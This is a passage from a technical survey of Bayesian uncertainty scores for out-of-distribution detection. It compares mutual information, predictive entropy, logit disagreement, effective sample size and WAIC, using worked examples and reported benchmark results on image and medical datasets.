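The first term is the predictive entropy, which is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the expected entropy, which is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew which sample was right. The expected entropy estimates the aleatoric part of the total, and the difference between the two terms is the epistemic part.

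Suppose there are two labels and two posterior samples. If the samples give the first label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the predictive entropy is 0.693 nats. Each sample's prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the expected entropy is also 0.325, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.368. If both samples give the first label a probability of 0.5, the predictive entropy and the expected entropy are both 0.693, so the mutual information is zero. The ambiguous shirt should resemble the second case, and the handwritten 7 would ideally resemble the first.

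Mutual information can't exceed log K for K classes, because the predictive entropy can't. It also can't exceed log M, because learning which of M equally likely samples is right gives at most log M nats of information. With ten classes and a five-member ensemble, the maximum is log 5 = 1.61 nats rather than log 10 = 2.30, and the ensemble reaches it if each member puts all its probability on a different label.

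A small set of samples also underestimates the mutual information of the full posterior. When the predictions differ only slightly, the average shortfall with M samples is about 1/M of the true value, or 20% with five. This hardly changes how inputs rank, since the proportion is similar for all of them, but a threshold chosen with five samples won't suit fifty.

### Equivalent forms

Mutual information is also the average KL divergence of the samples' predictions from the mean prediction:

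I(y;θ|x,D) = (1/M) Σ KL[p_m‖p̄]

The KL divergence of each sample's prediction p_m from the mean prediction p̄ equals −H[p_m] − Σ p_m(y) log p̄(y). Averaging over the samples turns p_m into p̄ in the second term, which becomes H[p̄]. The average divergence is therefore H[p̄] minus the average of H[p_m], which is the mutual information. In the example, both divergences are 0.368. Since a KL divergence is never negative, mutual information is zero only when every sample makes the same prediction.

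A third form concerns what the label would teach the model. Suppose someone labels x and adds it to the training data. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, writes the resulting change in the posterior as

p(θ|D,x,y) = p(θ|D) · p(y|x,θ) / p(y|x,D)

Observing a label raises the weight of the parameter settings that gave it a high probability and lowers the weight of the others. The KL divergence of the new posterior from the old one is the information gain from that label. Averaging this gain over the possible labels, each weighted by its predicted probability, gives the mutual information again. In the example, the two samples start with weights of 0.5 each. If the first label is observed, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, an information gain of 0.368. The second label gives the same gain with the weights swapped. When both samples predict 0.5, neither label changes the weights.

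Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive mutual information from prediction errors. The log loss is −log of the probability given to the true label. Its expected value is 0.693 when predicting with the average of the samples and 0.325 when predicting with the sample known to be right. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368. Other losses give other measures of disagreement, so one can test whether the log loss is a good choice for detection.

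### From choosing data to flagging inputs

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the value of an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce the entropy of the parameters. In 1992, David MacKay applied this idea to neural networks to decide which data points to collect next. Calculating the expected reduction directly takes a lot of computation, because it requires a new posterior for every label each candidate input might have.

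In 2011, Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which avoids computing entropies over the parameters. Mutual information is symmetric, so they used entropies over the labels instead, which require only the samples' predictions. BALD requests a label for the input with the highest mutual information. This tends to be an input on which the individual samples make confident predictions but the average prediction is uncertain.

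Training pushes posterior samples to agree on the training data, so they should disagree more often elsewhere. As a result, as MacKay had already noticed, his criterion tends in regression to select points at the edges of the input space, beyond the existing data, where the model is least certain. This is a drawback for someone collecting data, who may not care about those regions, but OoD detection requires it.

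An informative input can still be in-distribution. For example, a garment from a class with few training examples can have high mutual information. Conversely, the handwritten 7 has zero mutual information if every posterior sample classifies it as trousers with the same confidence. Hofman and colleagues also found that choosing training images with a measure that responds only to disagreement about the most likely class required fewer labels than choosing them with mutual information. On their OoD benchmarks, mutual information performed better than that measure.

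### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Many detectors score inputs by predictive entropy alone. This is the sum of mutual information and expected entropy, so an input can score highly because it is unfamiliar or merely because it is ambiguous. Andreas Kirsch and colleagues criticised this practice in a 2021 workshop paper subtitled "Predictive Entropy Considered Harmful".

Raina illustrates the problem with DirtyMNIST, a dataset in which half the images are ordinary MNIST digits and half are generated digits that a person could read as more than one number. Networks trained on it are rightly uncertain about the ambiguous half, and the entropies of their predictions on these digits overlap with those on FashionMNIST garments. An entropy threshold high enough to accept the ambiguous digits also accepts many garments.

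When few training images are ambiguous, predictive entropy can detect unfamiliar inputs better than mutual information. Suppose two posterior samples both give the top label a probability of 0.99 on ordinary inputs and 0.6 on an unfamiliar one. The predictive entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.673, while the mutual information stays at zero. Individual samples may well become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and mutual information subtracts this rise in entropy along with the noise from ambiguous images. With little noise to remove, the subtraction mostly discards useful evidence.

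Raina's experiments use clean datasets of this kind. Raina trained one Bayesian network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then drew 500 samples from a variational approximation to each posterior. Each test mixed 5,000 in-distribution images with 5,000 outliers. Predictive entropy had a higher AUROC than mutual information on seven of the eight dataset pairs, and on the eighth the two differed by 0.0003. The gap is wider at a strict threshold. When the detector accepts 95% of MNIST digits, mutual information misses 28.6% of FashionMNIST images and entropy misses 6.0%. Raina attributes this to the long tail of the mutual information scores.

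The CIFAR-10 results depend partly on an adjustment Raina made at test time, multiplying the standard deviations of the final layer's weights by 100 to make the samples vary more. The samples therefore come from a much wider distribution than the one fitted in training, and a different multiplier might have changed the ranking.

### Disagreement between logits

Raina's remedy is to measure disagreement in the logits, the numbers a classifier computes for each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one, which hides differences between large logits. Suppose one posterior sample gives the top class a logit of 10, another gives it 20, and both give the other nine classes logits of zero. The top class then has probabilities of 0.9996 and almost exactly 1, so the mutual information is close to zero even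 though one logit is twice the other.

The logit score takes each sample's logit for the predicted label, replaces any negative value with a tiny positive one, and rescales the M values to weights w_m that sum to one. It then computes

1 / Σ w_m²

The score is an effective sample size, which Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato previously applied to the likelihoods of generative models. It equals M when all the logits are the same and approaches one when a single logit dominates, so low values indicate OoD inputs. For example, logits of 10 and 20 give weights of 1/3 and 2/3, which yield a score of 1.8 out of 2.

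The table gives Raina's AUROCs. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, KMNIST contains Japanese characters, and notMNIST contains the letters A to J in various fonts. CIFAR-100 contains photographs much like those in CIFAR-10, Places365 contains scenes, and Textures contains surface patterns.

| Training data → outliers | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Logit disagreement |
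|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| MNIST → Omniglot | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| MNIST → KMNIST | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| MNIST → notMNIST | 0.954 | 0.960 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.948 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-10 → Places365 | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 → Textures | 0.939 | 0.949 | 0.950 |

Logit disagreement performs better than mutual information on seven pairs and almost the same on CIFAR-100. It performs better than predictive entropy on four pairs and worse on the other four. Two variants, the entropy of the weights and the standard deviation of the log-logits, gave nearly identical results, so the gain seems to come from using logits rather than the particular formula.

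Adding the same constant to all of a sample's logits changes the score but not the sample's predictions, which is a theoretical weakness of the score. Adding 100 to every logit of both samples in the example raises the score from 1.8 to 1.996, as if the disagreement had vanished. The likelihood of the training labels doesn't determine this constant, so the score depends partly on the prior and on the details of training. It also no longer measures how a new label would reweight the samples.

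### Does the log loss suit detection?

Hofman and colleagues compared mutual information with measures of disagreement derived from two other losses. The Brier loss gives the average squared distance between each sample's probabilities and the mean prediction. The zero-one loss gives the average amount by which a sample's highest probability exceeds the probability it assigns to the ensemble's most probable label. This second measure is zero whenever all the samples have the same most probable label.

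One experiment used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with posterior samples from a five-member ensemble, dropout, and a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights (here only those of the last layer). The outliers came from CIFAR-100, Places365 and SVHN. Mutual information had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of sampling method and outlier dataset. With the ensemble and SVHN, its AUROC was 0.872, against 0.868 for the Brier measure and 0.776 for the zero-one measure.

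The Brier measure was never far behind on CIFAR-10, but the gap could be much larger with ImageNet as the training data. Using dropout and SVHN outliers, mutual information scored 0.969 and the Brier measure 0.580. An approximation that Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive suggests a reason. When the samples differ only slightly,

I(y;θ|x,D) ≈ ½ Σ Var[p_k] / p̄_k

where the sum runs over the classes, p_k is a sample's probability for class k, and Var is the variance across samples. The Brier measure is the plain sum of the variances. Mutual information divides each variance by the class's average probability, so disagreement about improbable classes counts for more. ImageNet has a thousand classes, most of them improbable for any given image, and the plain sum may hardly register disagreement about them.

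Hofman and colleagues show that mutual information summarizes disagreement better than two alternatives. They did not include predictive entropy in the comparison, so their results don't contradict Raina's or establish whether a detector should use disagreement alone or total uncertainty. They also warn that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift, since a benchmark's outliers can differ from the training data in content, style or both.

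### Which classes the samples disagree about

Toure and Stephens use their approximation to divide mutual information among the classes. The contribution of class k is

C_k = Var[p_k] / (2 p̄_k)

For two samples predicting 0.6 and 0.4, the contributions sum to 0.0200, compared with an exact mutual information of 0.0201. The approximation gets worse as the disagreement grows, and it fails badly when only a few samples differ from the rest. If 99 of 100 samples give one label probability 1 and the last gives another label probability 1, the mutual information is 0.056 but the contributions sum to about 0.5. In such cases the sum is a different score, which is highly sensitive to a small minority of samples. Mutual information can also be split exactly into one term per class, but Toure and Stephens prefer C_k because the exact term for a class shrinks towards zero as the class's average probability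 does.

Both scores were tested on hospital records, using networks trained to predict deaths among intensive-care patients from 44 measurements in the MIMIC-III database. Records of newborns served as outliers. With 512 samples from a variational posterior, the summed contributions had an AUROC of 0.815 (standard deviation 0.017 over five runs) and mutual information had 0.802 (0.004). With a deep ensemble, they had 0.753 and 0.752. Neither difference between the scores is convincing. The choice of posterior approximation mattered much more, and the variational network did better than the ensemble, contrary to the usual ranking.

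In the same experiment, Toure and Stephens also scored each record by its highest predicted probability, with low values counting as unusual. With only two labels, this score ranks inputs exactly as predictive entropy does, provided that they took the probability from the averaged prediction, as they did in another experiment. Its AUROC was 0.688, far below the 0.802 of mutual information from the same variational network. Whether a patient will die is hard to predict from such measurements, so many ordinary records have high aleatoric uncertainty, and Kirsch and colleagues' argument implies that entropy should do badly under these conditions. This result and Raina's results on cleaner images suggest that which score works better depends largely on how much ambiguity the training data contain.

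Separating the contributions by class did not improve detection. The survival class's contribution was on average 2.15 times as high for newborns as for intensive-care patients, compared with 1.30 times for the mortality class. A detector that used the mortality class alone scored 0.740. With FashionMNIST as training data and KMNIST as outliers, the best single class, bags, scored 0.683, while all ten together scored 0.735. Nobody knows beforehand which classes an unfamiliar input will affect, so a detector has to add up the contributions of all of them. Separating them is more useful when some mistakes are worse than others. On images of diabetic eye disease, using the contributions of the serious grades to decide which cases to refer to a doctor reduced the number of serious cases wrongly accepted as safe.

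Toure and Stephens also tested whether mutual information is unaffected by aleatoric uncertainty. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones and measured the ratio of the percentage change in mutual information to that in expected entropy. The ratio was at most 0.04 for networks with a low-rank variational posterior over every layer (a form with fewer adjustable numbers), and averaged 0.11 for a full-rank version on FashionMNIST. When they froze a pretrained network and made only the final part Bayesian, it was between 0.74 and 1.83. Some increase in mutual information would be legitimate, because noisy labels carry less information about the parameters and should leave a wider posterior. But the large difference between training methods suggests that the formula alone doesn't guarantee that mutual information excludes aleatoric uncertainty.

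### A fixed threshold on new ultrasound scans

Benchmarks usually pair datasets that no user would confuse. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task the same and changes the source of the images. The researchers trained five networks to classify thyroid nodules as benign or malignant, using TN5000, a set of 5,000 ultrasound images. The system referred an image to a radiologist when the networks' disagreement, measured by mutual information, exceeded a threshold. They then applied the system, without adjustment, to 614 images from another dataset, TN3K.

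The researchers had set the threshold so that half of the TN5000 images used to choose it would pass. Only 126 of the TN3K images (20.5%) passed. The networks therefore disagreed more on the TN3K images, and their AUROC for telling malignant from benign nodules fell from 0.938 to 0.787. Used as an OoD detector, this threshold would flag about 80% of the TN3K images, but also about half of the TN5000 images. The paper doesn't report an AUROC for separating the two datasets. Some of the shift may be an artefact, because the researchers cropped the nodules differently in each dataset.

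The system was sometimes wrong about images that passed the threshold. With a looser threshold, chosen to let 80% of the TN5000 images through, it recommended a biopsy for 221 of the TN3K images, and 138 of these nodules (62%) were malignant, compared with 95% on TN5000. TN3K contains a smaller share of malignant nodules, which by itself would lower the figure from 95% to about 83%. Most of the remaining drop must come from worse performance on benign or malignant images with too little disagreement to trigger a review.

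Within TN5000, mutual information was also the worst of three scores at identifying misclassified images, behind the variance of the predictions and the highest predicted probability. This doesn't count against it as an OoD detector. An ambiguous nodule is easy to misclassify even if all five networks agree that it is ambiguous, so a score for finding errors should include aleatoric uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues show more generally that the best order for rejecting predictions is by total uncertainty.

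### Objections to mutual information

In 2023, Lisa Wimmer and colleagues questioned whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. They listed properties that such a measure should have, and mutual information lacks some of them.

Epistemic uncertainty should arguably be greatest under complete ignorance, which can be represented by treating every possible prediction as equally plausible. For two labels, the samples' probabilities are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The predictive entropy is 0.693 nats and the expected entropy is 0.5, so the mutual information is only 0.193. It reaches its maximum of 0.693 when half the samples are certain of one label and half are certain of the other. A detector based on mutual information may therefore give too low a score to an unfamiliar input if the samples are individually uncertain as well as inconsistent with each other.

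The axioms also require epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when all the predictions move by the same amount, which leaves their spread unchanged. Mutual information violates this requirement. Two samples at 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020, whereas two at 0.01 and 0.21 have 0.062. Toure and Stephens defend this behaviour because without it, disagreement about rare classes would almost disappear from the score. The detection results support them, since the Brier measure, which is unaffected by such a move, did worse than mutual information in all of Hofman and colleagues' comparisons. However, those comparisons test how well a score ranks images, and a score can do that well without measuring epistemic uncertainty in the sense the axioms require.

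Toure and Stephens also report that mutual information can violate a third axiom, under which epistemic uncertainty should increase when the predictions spread out around the same average. Hofman and colleagues' analysis implies that mutual information at least can't decrease in this case. The predictive entropy stays the same because it depends only on the average prediction, and the expected entropy can only fall or stay the same because entropy is concave.

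### Comparing the samples with one another

Kajetan Schweighofer and colleagues object to the role of the average prediction, which may not match the prediction of any plausible model. They compare the samples directly, using the expected pairwise KL divergence

(1/M²) Σ Σ KL[p_m‖p_n]

where the sums run over all ordered pairs of samples. This equals the mutual information plus the average of KL[p̄‖p_m], the divergence taken in the opposite direction. For the samples at 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.368 + 0.511 = 0.879.

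The pairwise divergence has no upper bound. For samples at 0.999 and 0.001, the mutual information is 0.685, close to its limit, while the pairwise divergence is 3.45. The pairwise divergence keeps rising as the predictions become more extreme, and it is infinite if one sample gives zero probability to a label that another gives a positive probability. This may help to separate inputs that all have nearly the maximum mutual information, but it also lets a single overconfident sample dominate the score. Gillis and Trappenberg also list a pairwise measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which avoids this problem. For any two samples, that divergence equals their mutual information, so it never exceeds 0.693.

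Neither Hofman and colleagues' detection tables nor the main comparison by Toure and Stephens includes a pairwise divergence, so their results don't show whether one would detect outliers better than mutual information. If all the samples make the same prediction on an unfamiliar input, every pairwise divergence is zero and can't flag the input. Predictive entropy still can, but only if the shared prediction is uncertain.

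## How can disagreement be measured when there are no labels?

Disagreement in a generative model has to be measured from likelihoods, because there are no label probabilities to compare. Given an image x, each of the M posterior samples θ_m gives a single number, the likelihood p(x|θ_m). Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato start by asking how much the posterior would change if x were added to the training data, a question that also arises with classifiers.

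### The normalised likelihood weights

Adding x to the data D changes the posterior by the same rule as adding a label:

p(θ|D,x) = p(θ|D) · p(x|θ) / p(x|D)

Here p(x|D) is the average of p(x|θ) over the posterior. With M posterior samples, each starts with a weight of 1/M, and after the update sample m has the weight

w_m = p(x|θ_m) / Σ p(x|θ_n)

where the sum runs over all M samples. These are the normalised likelihood weights. They describe the updated posterior without any retraining. If every sample gives x the same likelihood, the weights stay at 1/M and x has taught the model nothing. If one sample gives x a far higher likelihood than the rest, it takes nearly all the weight.

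Suppose four samples give an image log-likelihoods of −100, −101, −102 and −103. Subtracting the highest leaves 0, −1, −2 and −3, and exponentiating gives 1, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050. Dividing by their sum, 1.553, gives weights of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. The subtraction matters because standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about e⁻⁷⁴⁵, and a colour image can have a log-likelihood in the negative thousands.

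With a classifier, nobody knows the label in advance, so mutual information averages the information gain over the possible labels. Without labels, the detector already has x, so there is nothing to average over. The mutual information between x and θ would be the average gain over all the images the model might generate, which is a single number for the whole model and can't be used to distinguish one image from another.

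### Why compare the likelihoods instead of averaging them?

Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not help Nalisnick and colleagues, because the average of M likelihoods is always close to the highest one on a log scale. The average is at most the highest likelihood and at least 1/M of it, so its logarithm is within log M of the highest log-likelihood. For five models that is 1.61 nats, compared with a gap of about 2,290 nats between house numbers and CIFAR-10 images. A classifier's average behaves differently because label probabilities must sum to one. A network that gives "bag" a high probability must give "sandal" a low one, so averaging two confident networks that disagree produces an uncertain prediction. An average of five densities is still high when one is very high and four are low.

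Comparing the likelihoods may work better because the training data constrain them more for some images than for others. The best fit maximizes the average log-likelihood of the training images, so a small change in the parameters from there hardly affects that average. The fit doesn't maximize the log-likelihood of an image from outside the training distribution, so the same change can affect it more.

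For example, samples from a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions lie near a radius of 31.6. If two posterior samples put the standard deviation at 0.99 and 1.01, their log-densities differ by 0.003 nats at that radius and by 20 nats at the origin. Each density is highest at the origin, so neither alone would identify it as out-of-distribution, but the large difference between them does.

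The example makes the method look more effective than it would usually be for this model, because a posterior that wide would correspond to only about five training points. With 25,000 points, the two samples would be very close together and would differ by only about 0.28 nats at the origin. A large network has far more adjustable parameters than this one-parameter Gaussian, so its posterior samples can disagree more.

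### Four scores

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato use the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / Σ w_m²

In the example, the effective sample size is 2.09 out of a possible 4. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, interpret it as the average number of pairs one must draw to get the same sample twice in one pair, when samples are drawn at random with probabilities equal to their weights.

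The name comes from importance sampling. The M samples came from the old posterior, and the weights make them stand in for the new one. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws from the new posterior would be worth as much. As an estimate of that number the formula can be poor. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, note that its derivation requires several approximations and strong assumptions. They explain its popularity by another property, which is that it measures how far the weights are from equal:

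Σ (w_m − 1/M)² = 1/ESS − 1/M

A detector only needs the second property, since it has to rank images and not to estimate the accuracy of a simulation.

Glazunov and Zarras proposed two alternatives. One is the Shannon entropy of the weights, H[w] = −Σ w_m log w_m, which is 0.95 nats in the example. The other is the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods (with M − 1 in the denominator), which is 1.29 nats.

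The fourth score, which is older than these three, is the mean of the log-likelihoods minus their variance. In the example, that is −101.5 − 1.67 = −103.2. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, adapted it from the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which statisticians use to estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data. They used five independently trained models as the posterior samples.

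| Score | When all samples agree | When they disagree | Example | Suggests OoD when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | M | falls towards 1 | 2.09 | low |
| Entropy of the weights | log M | falls towards 0 | 0.95 | low |
| Standard deviation | 0 | rises without limit | 1.29 | high |
| WAIC | the shared log-likelihood | falls without limit | −103.2 | low |

### How far the posterior moves

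The entropy score has an exact interpretation. Before the update every weight is 1/M, so the KL divergence of the new posterior from the old one is

Σ w_m log (w_m / (1/M)) = log M − H[w]

This is the information gain from observing x. In the example it is 1.39 − 0.95 = 0.44 nats. Glazunov and Zarras introduced the entropy simply to capture variation between models, but ranking images by low entropy is the same as ranking them by high information gain.

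The effective sample size has a similar interpretation, using a family of divergences named after Alfréd Rényi. The Rényi divergence of order β between the weights and equal weights is

D_β = (1/(β − 1)) log Σ w_m^β (1/M)^(1−β)

As β approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At β = 2 it is log (M Σ w_m²), which equals log M − log ESS, or 1.39 − 0.74 = 0.65 nats in the example.

Martino and Elvira describe the same relationship in terms of entropies. The effective sample size is the exponential of the order-2 Rényi entropy, and the perplexity is the exponential of the order-1 entropy, which is the Shannon entropy. Order 0 counts the nonzero weights, and infinite order depends only on the largest weight. For the four weights in the example, orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity give 4, 2.58, 2.09 and 1.55. The value never rises with the order, because higher orders give less importance to small weights.

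In Martino and Elvira's simulations, orders above 2 worked best for estimating the accuracy of importance sampling. This is weak evidence about detection, where the small weights may be informative.

### The limit of Proposition 1

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato justify their score with a different divergence. They take the KL divergence in the opposite direction, of the old posterior from the new one:

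KL[old‖new] = −(1/M) Σ log (M w_m)

This reverse divergence also equals the log of the average likelihood minus the average log-likelihood. In the example these are −100.95 and −101.50, so the divergence is 0.55 nats.

Their Proposition 1 states that an input maximises the effective sample size if and only if it minimises the reverse divergence, and minimises the effective sample size if and only if it maximises the divergence. They describe this as showing that maximising one is equivalent to minimising the other, but the proof covers only the extremes. Equal weights give the highest effective sample size and a divergence of zero. For the other extreme, the proof needs the assumption that every weight exceeds some tiny positive number ε. Without it, the divergence is infinite whether one weight is zero or all but one are. Martino and colleagues call a measure degenerate if it reaches an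 extreme value at such additional points. With the assumption, the effective sample size is lowest and the divergence highest when one sample has all the weight that ε allows.

A detector also has to rank the inputs in between, where the two can disagree. For example, with three posterior samples, input A might have weights of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, and input B might have weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15.

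| Score | Input A | Input B | More unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 2.00 | 1.87 | B |
| Reverse KL divergence | 1.67 | 0.29 | A |
| Information gain | 0.40 | 0.28 | A |
| Standard deviation | 3.59 | 0.89 | A |

Two samples give A the same likelihood, and the third gives it a likelihood 500 times lower, so the third sample's weight is about 0.001. The effective sample size squares this weight, which makes it negligible, so the result is almost the same as if there were only the two agreeing samples. The reverse divergence uses the weight's logarithm, which is large in magnitude, so the third sample's disagreement raises it substantially.

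The example also shows that the proposition needs inputs that reach the extremes. If A and B were the only inputs, A would have the highest effective sample size, but B would have the lowest reverse divergence. The order-2 Rényi divergence gives the score a meaning even without the proposition. The stronger reading, that ranking by effective sample size is the same as ranking by KL divergence, is false for both directions of the divergence, since the information gain is also larger for A than for B.

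The choice of score hardly matters when the samples nearly agree. If the log-likelihoods have a small variance v, computed by dividing by M, then both KL divergences are close to v/2 and the order-2 divergence is close to v, so all these scores rank inputs in nearly the same order. The rankings start to differ when the disagreement reaches about one nat.

### WAIC mixes two quantities

WAIC subtracts a penalty for disagreement, the variance of the log-likelihood across posterior samples, from the average log-likelihood. Suppose an ordinary garment has a mean log-likelihood of −300 and a standard deviation of 2, and an unfamiliar digit has a mean of −240 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The garment scores −304 and the digit −296.25, so WAIC rates the digit as more ordinary, even though its standard deviation is almost four times as large.

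According to Glazunov and Zarras, WAIC's main weakness is that log-likelihoods vary so much from one image to another that this obscures the variation between models on a single image. They expect the problem to grow with the complexity of the training data.

The mean is in nats and the variance is in squared nats, so the balance between them depends on the unit. In bits, the garment above scores about −441 and the digit −463, which reverses their order. Dividing log-likelihoods by the number of pixels, as is common when reporting results, would almost eliminate the variance term. Natural logarithms of whole-image likelihoods are correct for Watanabe's criterion, but Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato point out that its guarantee assumes a fixed data distribution. An OoD image violates that assumption, so the theory does not show that subtracting one variance is the right correction for it.

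Glazunov and Zarras print the WAIC formula without logarithms, as the mean of the likelihoods minus their variance. With likelihoods near e⁻¹⁰⁰, the variance would be around e⁻²⁰⁰, so WAIC would rank images exactly as the mean likelihood does. Their results for the two scores differ, so they presumably used logarithms in the calculation.

Choi and colleagues had doubts about WAIC themselves. They fitted ten Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian, leaving out part of the data each time, and found that WAIC was highest at the origin and fell steadily with distance. It should therefore miss images that lie closer to the centre than the training data, as the house-number images seem to do. To their surprise, WAIC computed from an ensemble of Glow models separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

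The size of the disagreement may resolve the puzzle. To overcome a gap of 2,290 nats, the variance for house numbers has to be higher by more than 2,290. A standard deviation of 48 nats would be enough, which is 0.016 nats for each of the 3,072 pixel values. Choi and colleagues suggest that the likelihoods of such different images may be very sensitive to how each model's training began. A spread of 48 nats would have little effect on an average of the same five likelihoods, because the average stays within 1.61 nats of the highest.

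### Changing the coordinates

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato don't discuss what a change of coordinates does to their score, but the answer follows from the definitions. If y = g(x) is an invertible change of variable, then for every posterior sample

log p(y|θ_m) = log p(x|θ_m) + c(x)

where c(x) depends on the image and not on the sample. In the weights, the factor e^c(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The effective sample size, the entropy and both KL divergences therefore stay exactly the same. So does the standard deviation, because adding a constant to every number in a list doesn't change its spread.

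WAIC's variance term also stays the same, but its mean term shifts by c(x). A common preprocessing step for flows replaces each pixel value v, between 0 and 1, with log (v/(1 − v)), which adds log (v(1 − v)) to the log-density for each pixel. This lowers the log-density of a 784-pixel image by 1,087 nats if every value is 0.5 and by 3,618 nats if every value is 0.99. The two images' WAIC scores therefore shift by about 2,500 nats relative to each other, although the models disagree exactly as much as before.

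The cancellation applies to a fixed set of models described in two ways. New models trained on the transformed pixels would generally have different densities, so their disagreement would also differ.

### Saturation

Scores that use the weights have a ceiling on the disagreement they can record. The limit follows from a short calculation, which none of these papers needs for its argument. Suppose the log-likelihoods are roughly normal across posterior samples, with standard deviation s. The likelihoods then follow a log-normal distribution, and for a large number of samples

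ESS / M ≈ (E[p])² / E[p²] = exp(−s²)

By the same reasoning, the information gain is about s²/2, so the perplexity falls as M exp(−s²/2). With 200 samples, the number Glazunov and Zarras used, the formula for effective sample size gives 74 when s = 1, 3.7 when s = 2 and 0.02 when s = 3. The last value is impossible because neither score can fall below one. The formula gives values that are too low at larger spreads because the rare, very high likelihoods that dominate E[p²] are usually missing from a set of 200. Placing 200 log-likelihoods at the typical positions of 200 normal draws gives a better estimate.

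| Standard deviation (nats) | Large-sample formula | Typical set of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 83 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 5 | far below 1 | 2 |

The score falls through most of its range once the samples' log-likelihoods differ by a few nats, which is a small difference for an image. If one sample's log-likelihood is higher by just 0.01 nats per pixel, the total difference over 784 pixels is about 7.8 nats. The samples may therefore differ by several nats even on ordinary images, leaving little room for the score to fall further on unfamiliar ones.

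A saturated score depends mainly on the few highest likelihoods. Suppose four models give one image log-likelihoods of 0, −10, −20 and −30 (after subtracting the highest). The effective sample size is 1.0001 and the standard deviation is 12.9. If they give a second image 0, 0, −100 and −200, the effective sample size is 2 and the standard deviation is 95.7. The second image looks more ordinary by effective sample size because two models happen to give it the same highest likelihood.

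Entropy saturates more slowly than the effective sample size, and the standard deviation doesn't saturate at all. This may partly explain why the standard deviation did better than the other two with two of the three sampling methods Glazunov and Zarras tested. The reverse KL divergence doesn't saturate either. When one sample dominates, it is roughly the highest log-likelihood minus the mean log-likelihood, minus log M, which keeps growing with their spread. So the divergence that Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato used to justify their score would still distinguish inputs after the score itself had saturated.

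The standard deviation has a drawback too, because it can't distinguish a single badly trained model from an image that would overturn the posterior. If 199 models agree exactly on an image's log-likelihood and one differs by 100 nats, the standard deviation is 7.1 nats whether the odd model is higher or lower. If it is lower, updating the posterior on the image removes only that model, and the effective sample size is 199. If it is higher, that model takes all the weight and the effective sample size is 1.

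### Information missing from the weights

The weights don't measure how likely the image is overall. If all four log-likelihoods are −100, or all four are −10,000, the weights are equal and the standard deviation is zero. An image to which every posterior sample assigns the same low likelihood is therefore not flagged. WAIC would flag it because it keeps the mean log-likelihood.

The weights also do not show where the samples lie in parameter space. Martino and Elvira warn that equal weights can occur when all the samples are very close together, or when they all lie in a flat tail of the distribution they are supposed to represent. For a detector, that distribution is the updated posterior. An image might shift the exact posterior towards parameter settings unlike any of the M samples, and the effective sample size would still be M if the samples explained the image equally badly.

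With VAEs, some of the apparent disagreement is estimation error, because the likelihoods are estimated by importance sampling. If the log-likelihood estimates have independent random errors with standard deviation e, the observed variance is s² + e². With e equal to one nat, even identical models would have an effective sample size of about 37% of M. The errors are probably larger on unfamiliar images, where the encoder proposes poor codes. This could make those images easier to detect, but the extra variation would come from the encoder and the limited number of codes, not from uncertainty about the decoder's parameters.

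## How well does disagreement detect unfamiliar images?

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato tested the effective sample size on a Bayesian VAE, which keeps many decoders instead of one. This measure separated garments from digits far better than the likelihood did. Later experiments with other VAEs confirmed this, but experiments with flows have given conflicting results.

### Building a Bayesian VAE

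To sample decoders, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato use stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which moves through the possible parameter settings like a ball rolling over a landscape. The height of the landscape at θ is

U(θ) = −Σ log p(x|θ) − log p(θ)

where the sum runs over the training data, so settings with high posterior probability lie in the valleys. At each step, the sampler estimates the slope from a small batch of images and scales up the batch's contribution to stand for the whole dataset (by 600 for a batch of 100 from 60,000 images). The slope changes the ball's velocity, friction slows it down, and random noise stops it from settling. In theory, if the steps are small enough, the ball spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability.

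A VAE can't compute log p(x|θ) exactly, so the evidence lower bound takes its place. The samples therefore favour decoders that suit the current encoder as well as decoders that fit the data.

The sampler discards the first pass through the training data, then stores one set of weights after each later pass. This takes little more computation than ordinary training. But a network trained on each image only once or twice has probably not converged, so the earliest samples may fit the data much worse than later ones. The paper calls these settings robust but doesn't state how many samples the experiments used.

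The model has two versions. In one, all the decoders share a single encoder trained by an ordinary optimiser. The other also samples the encoder and stores encoders and decoders in pairs.

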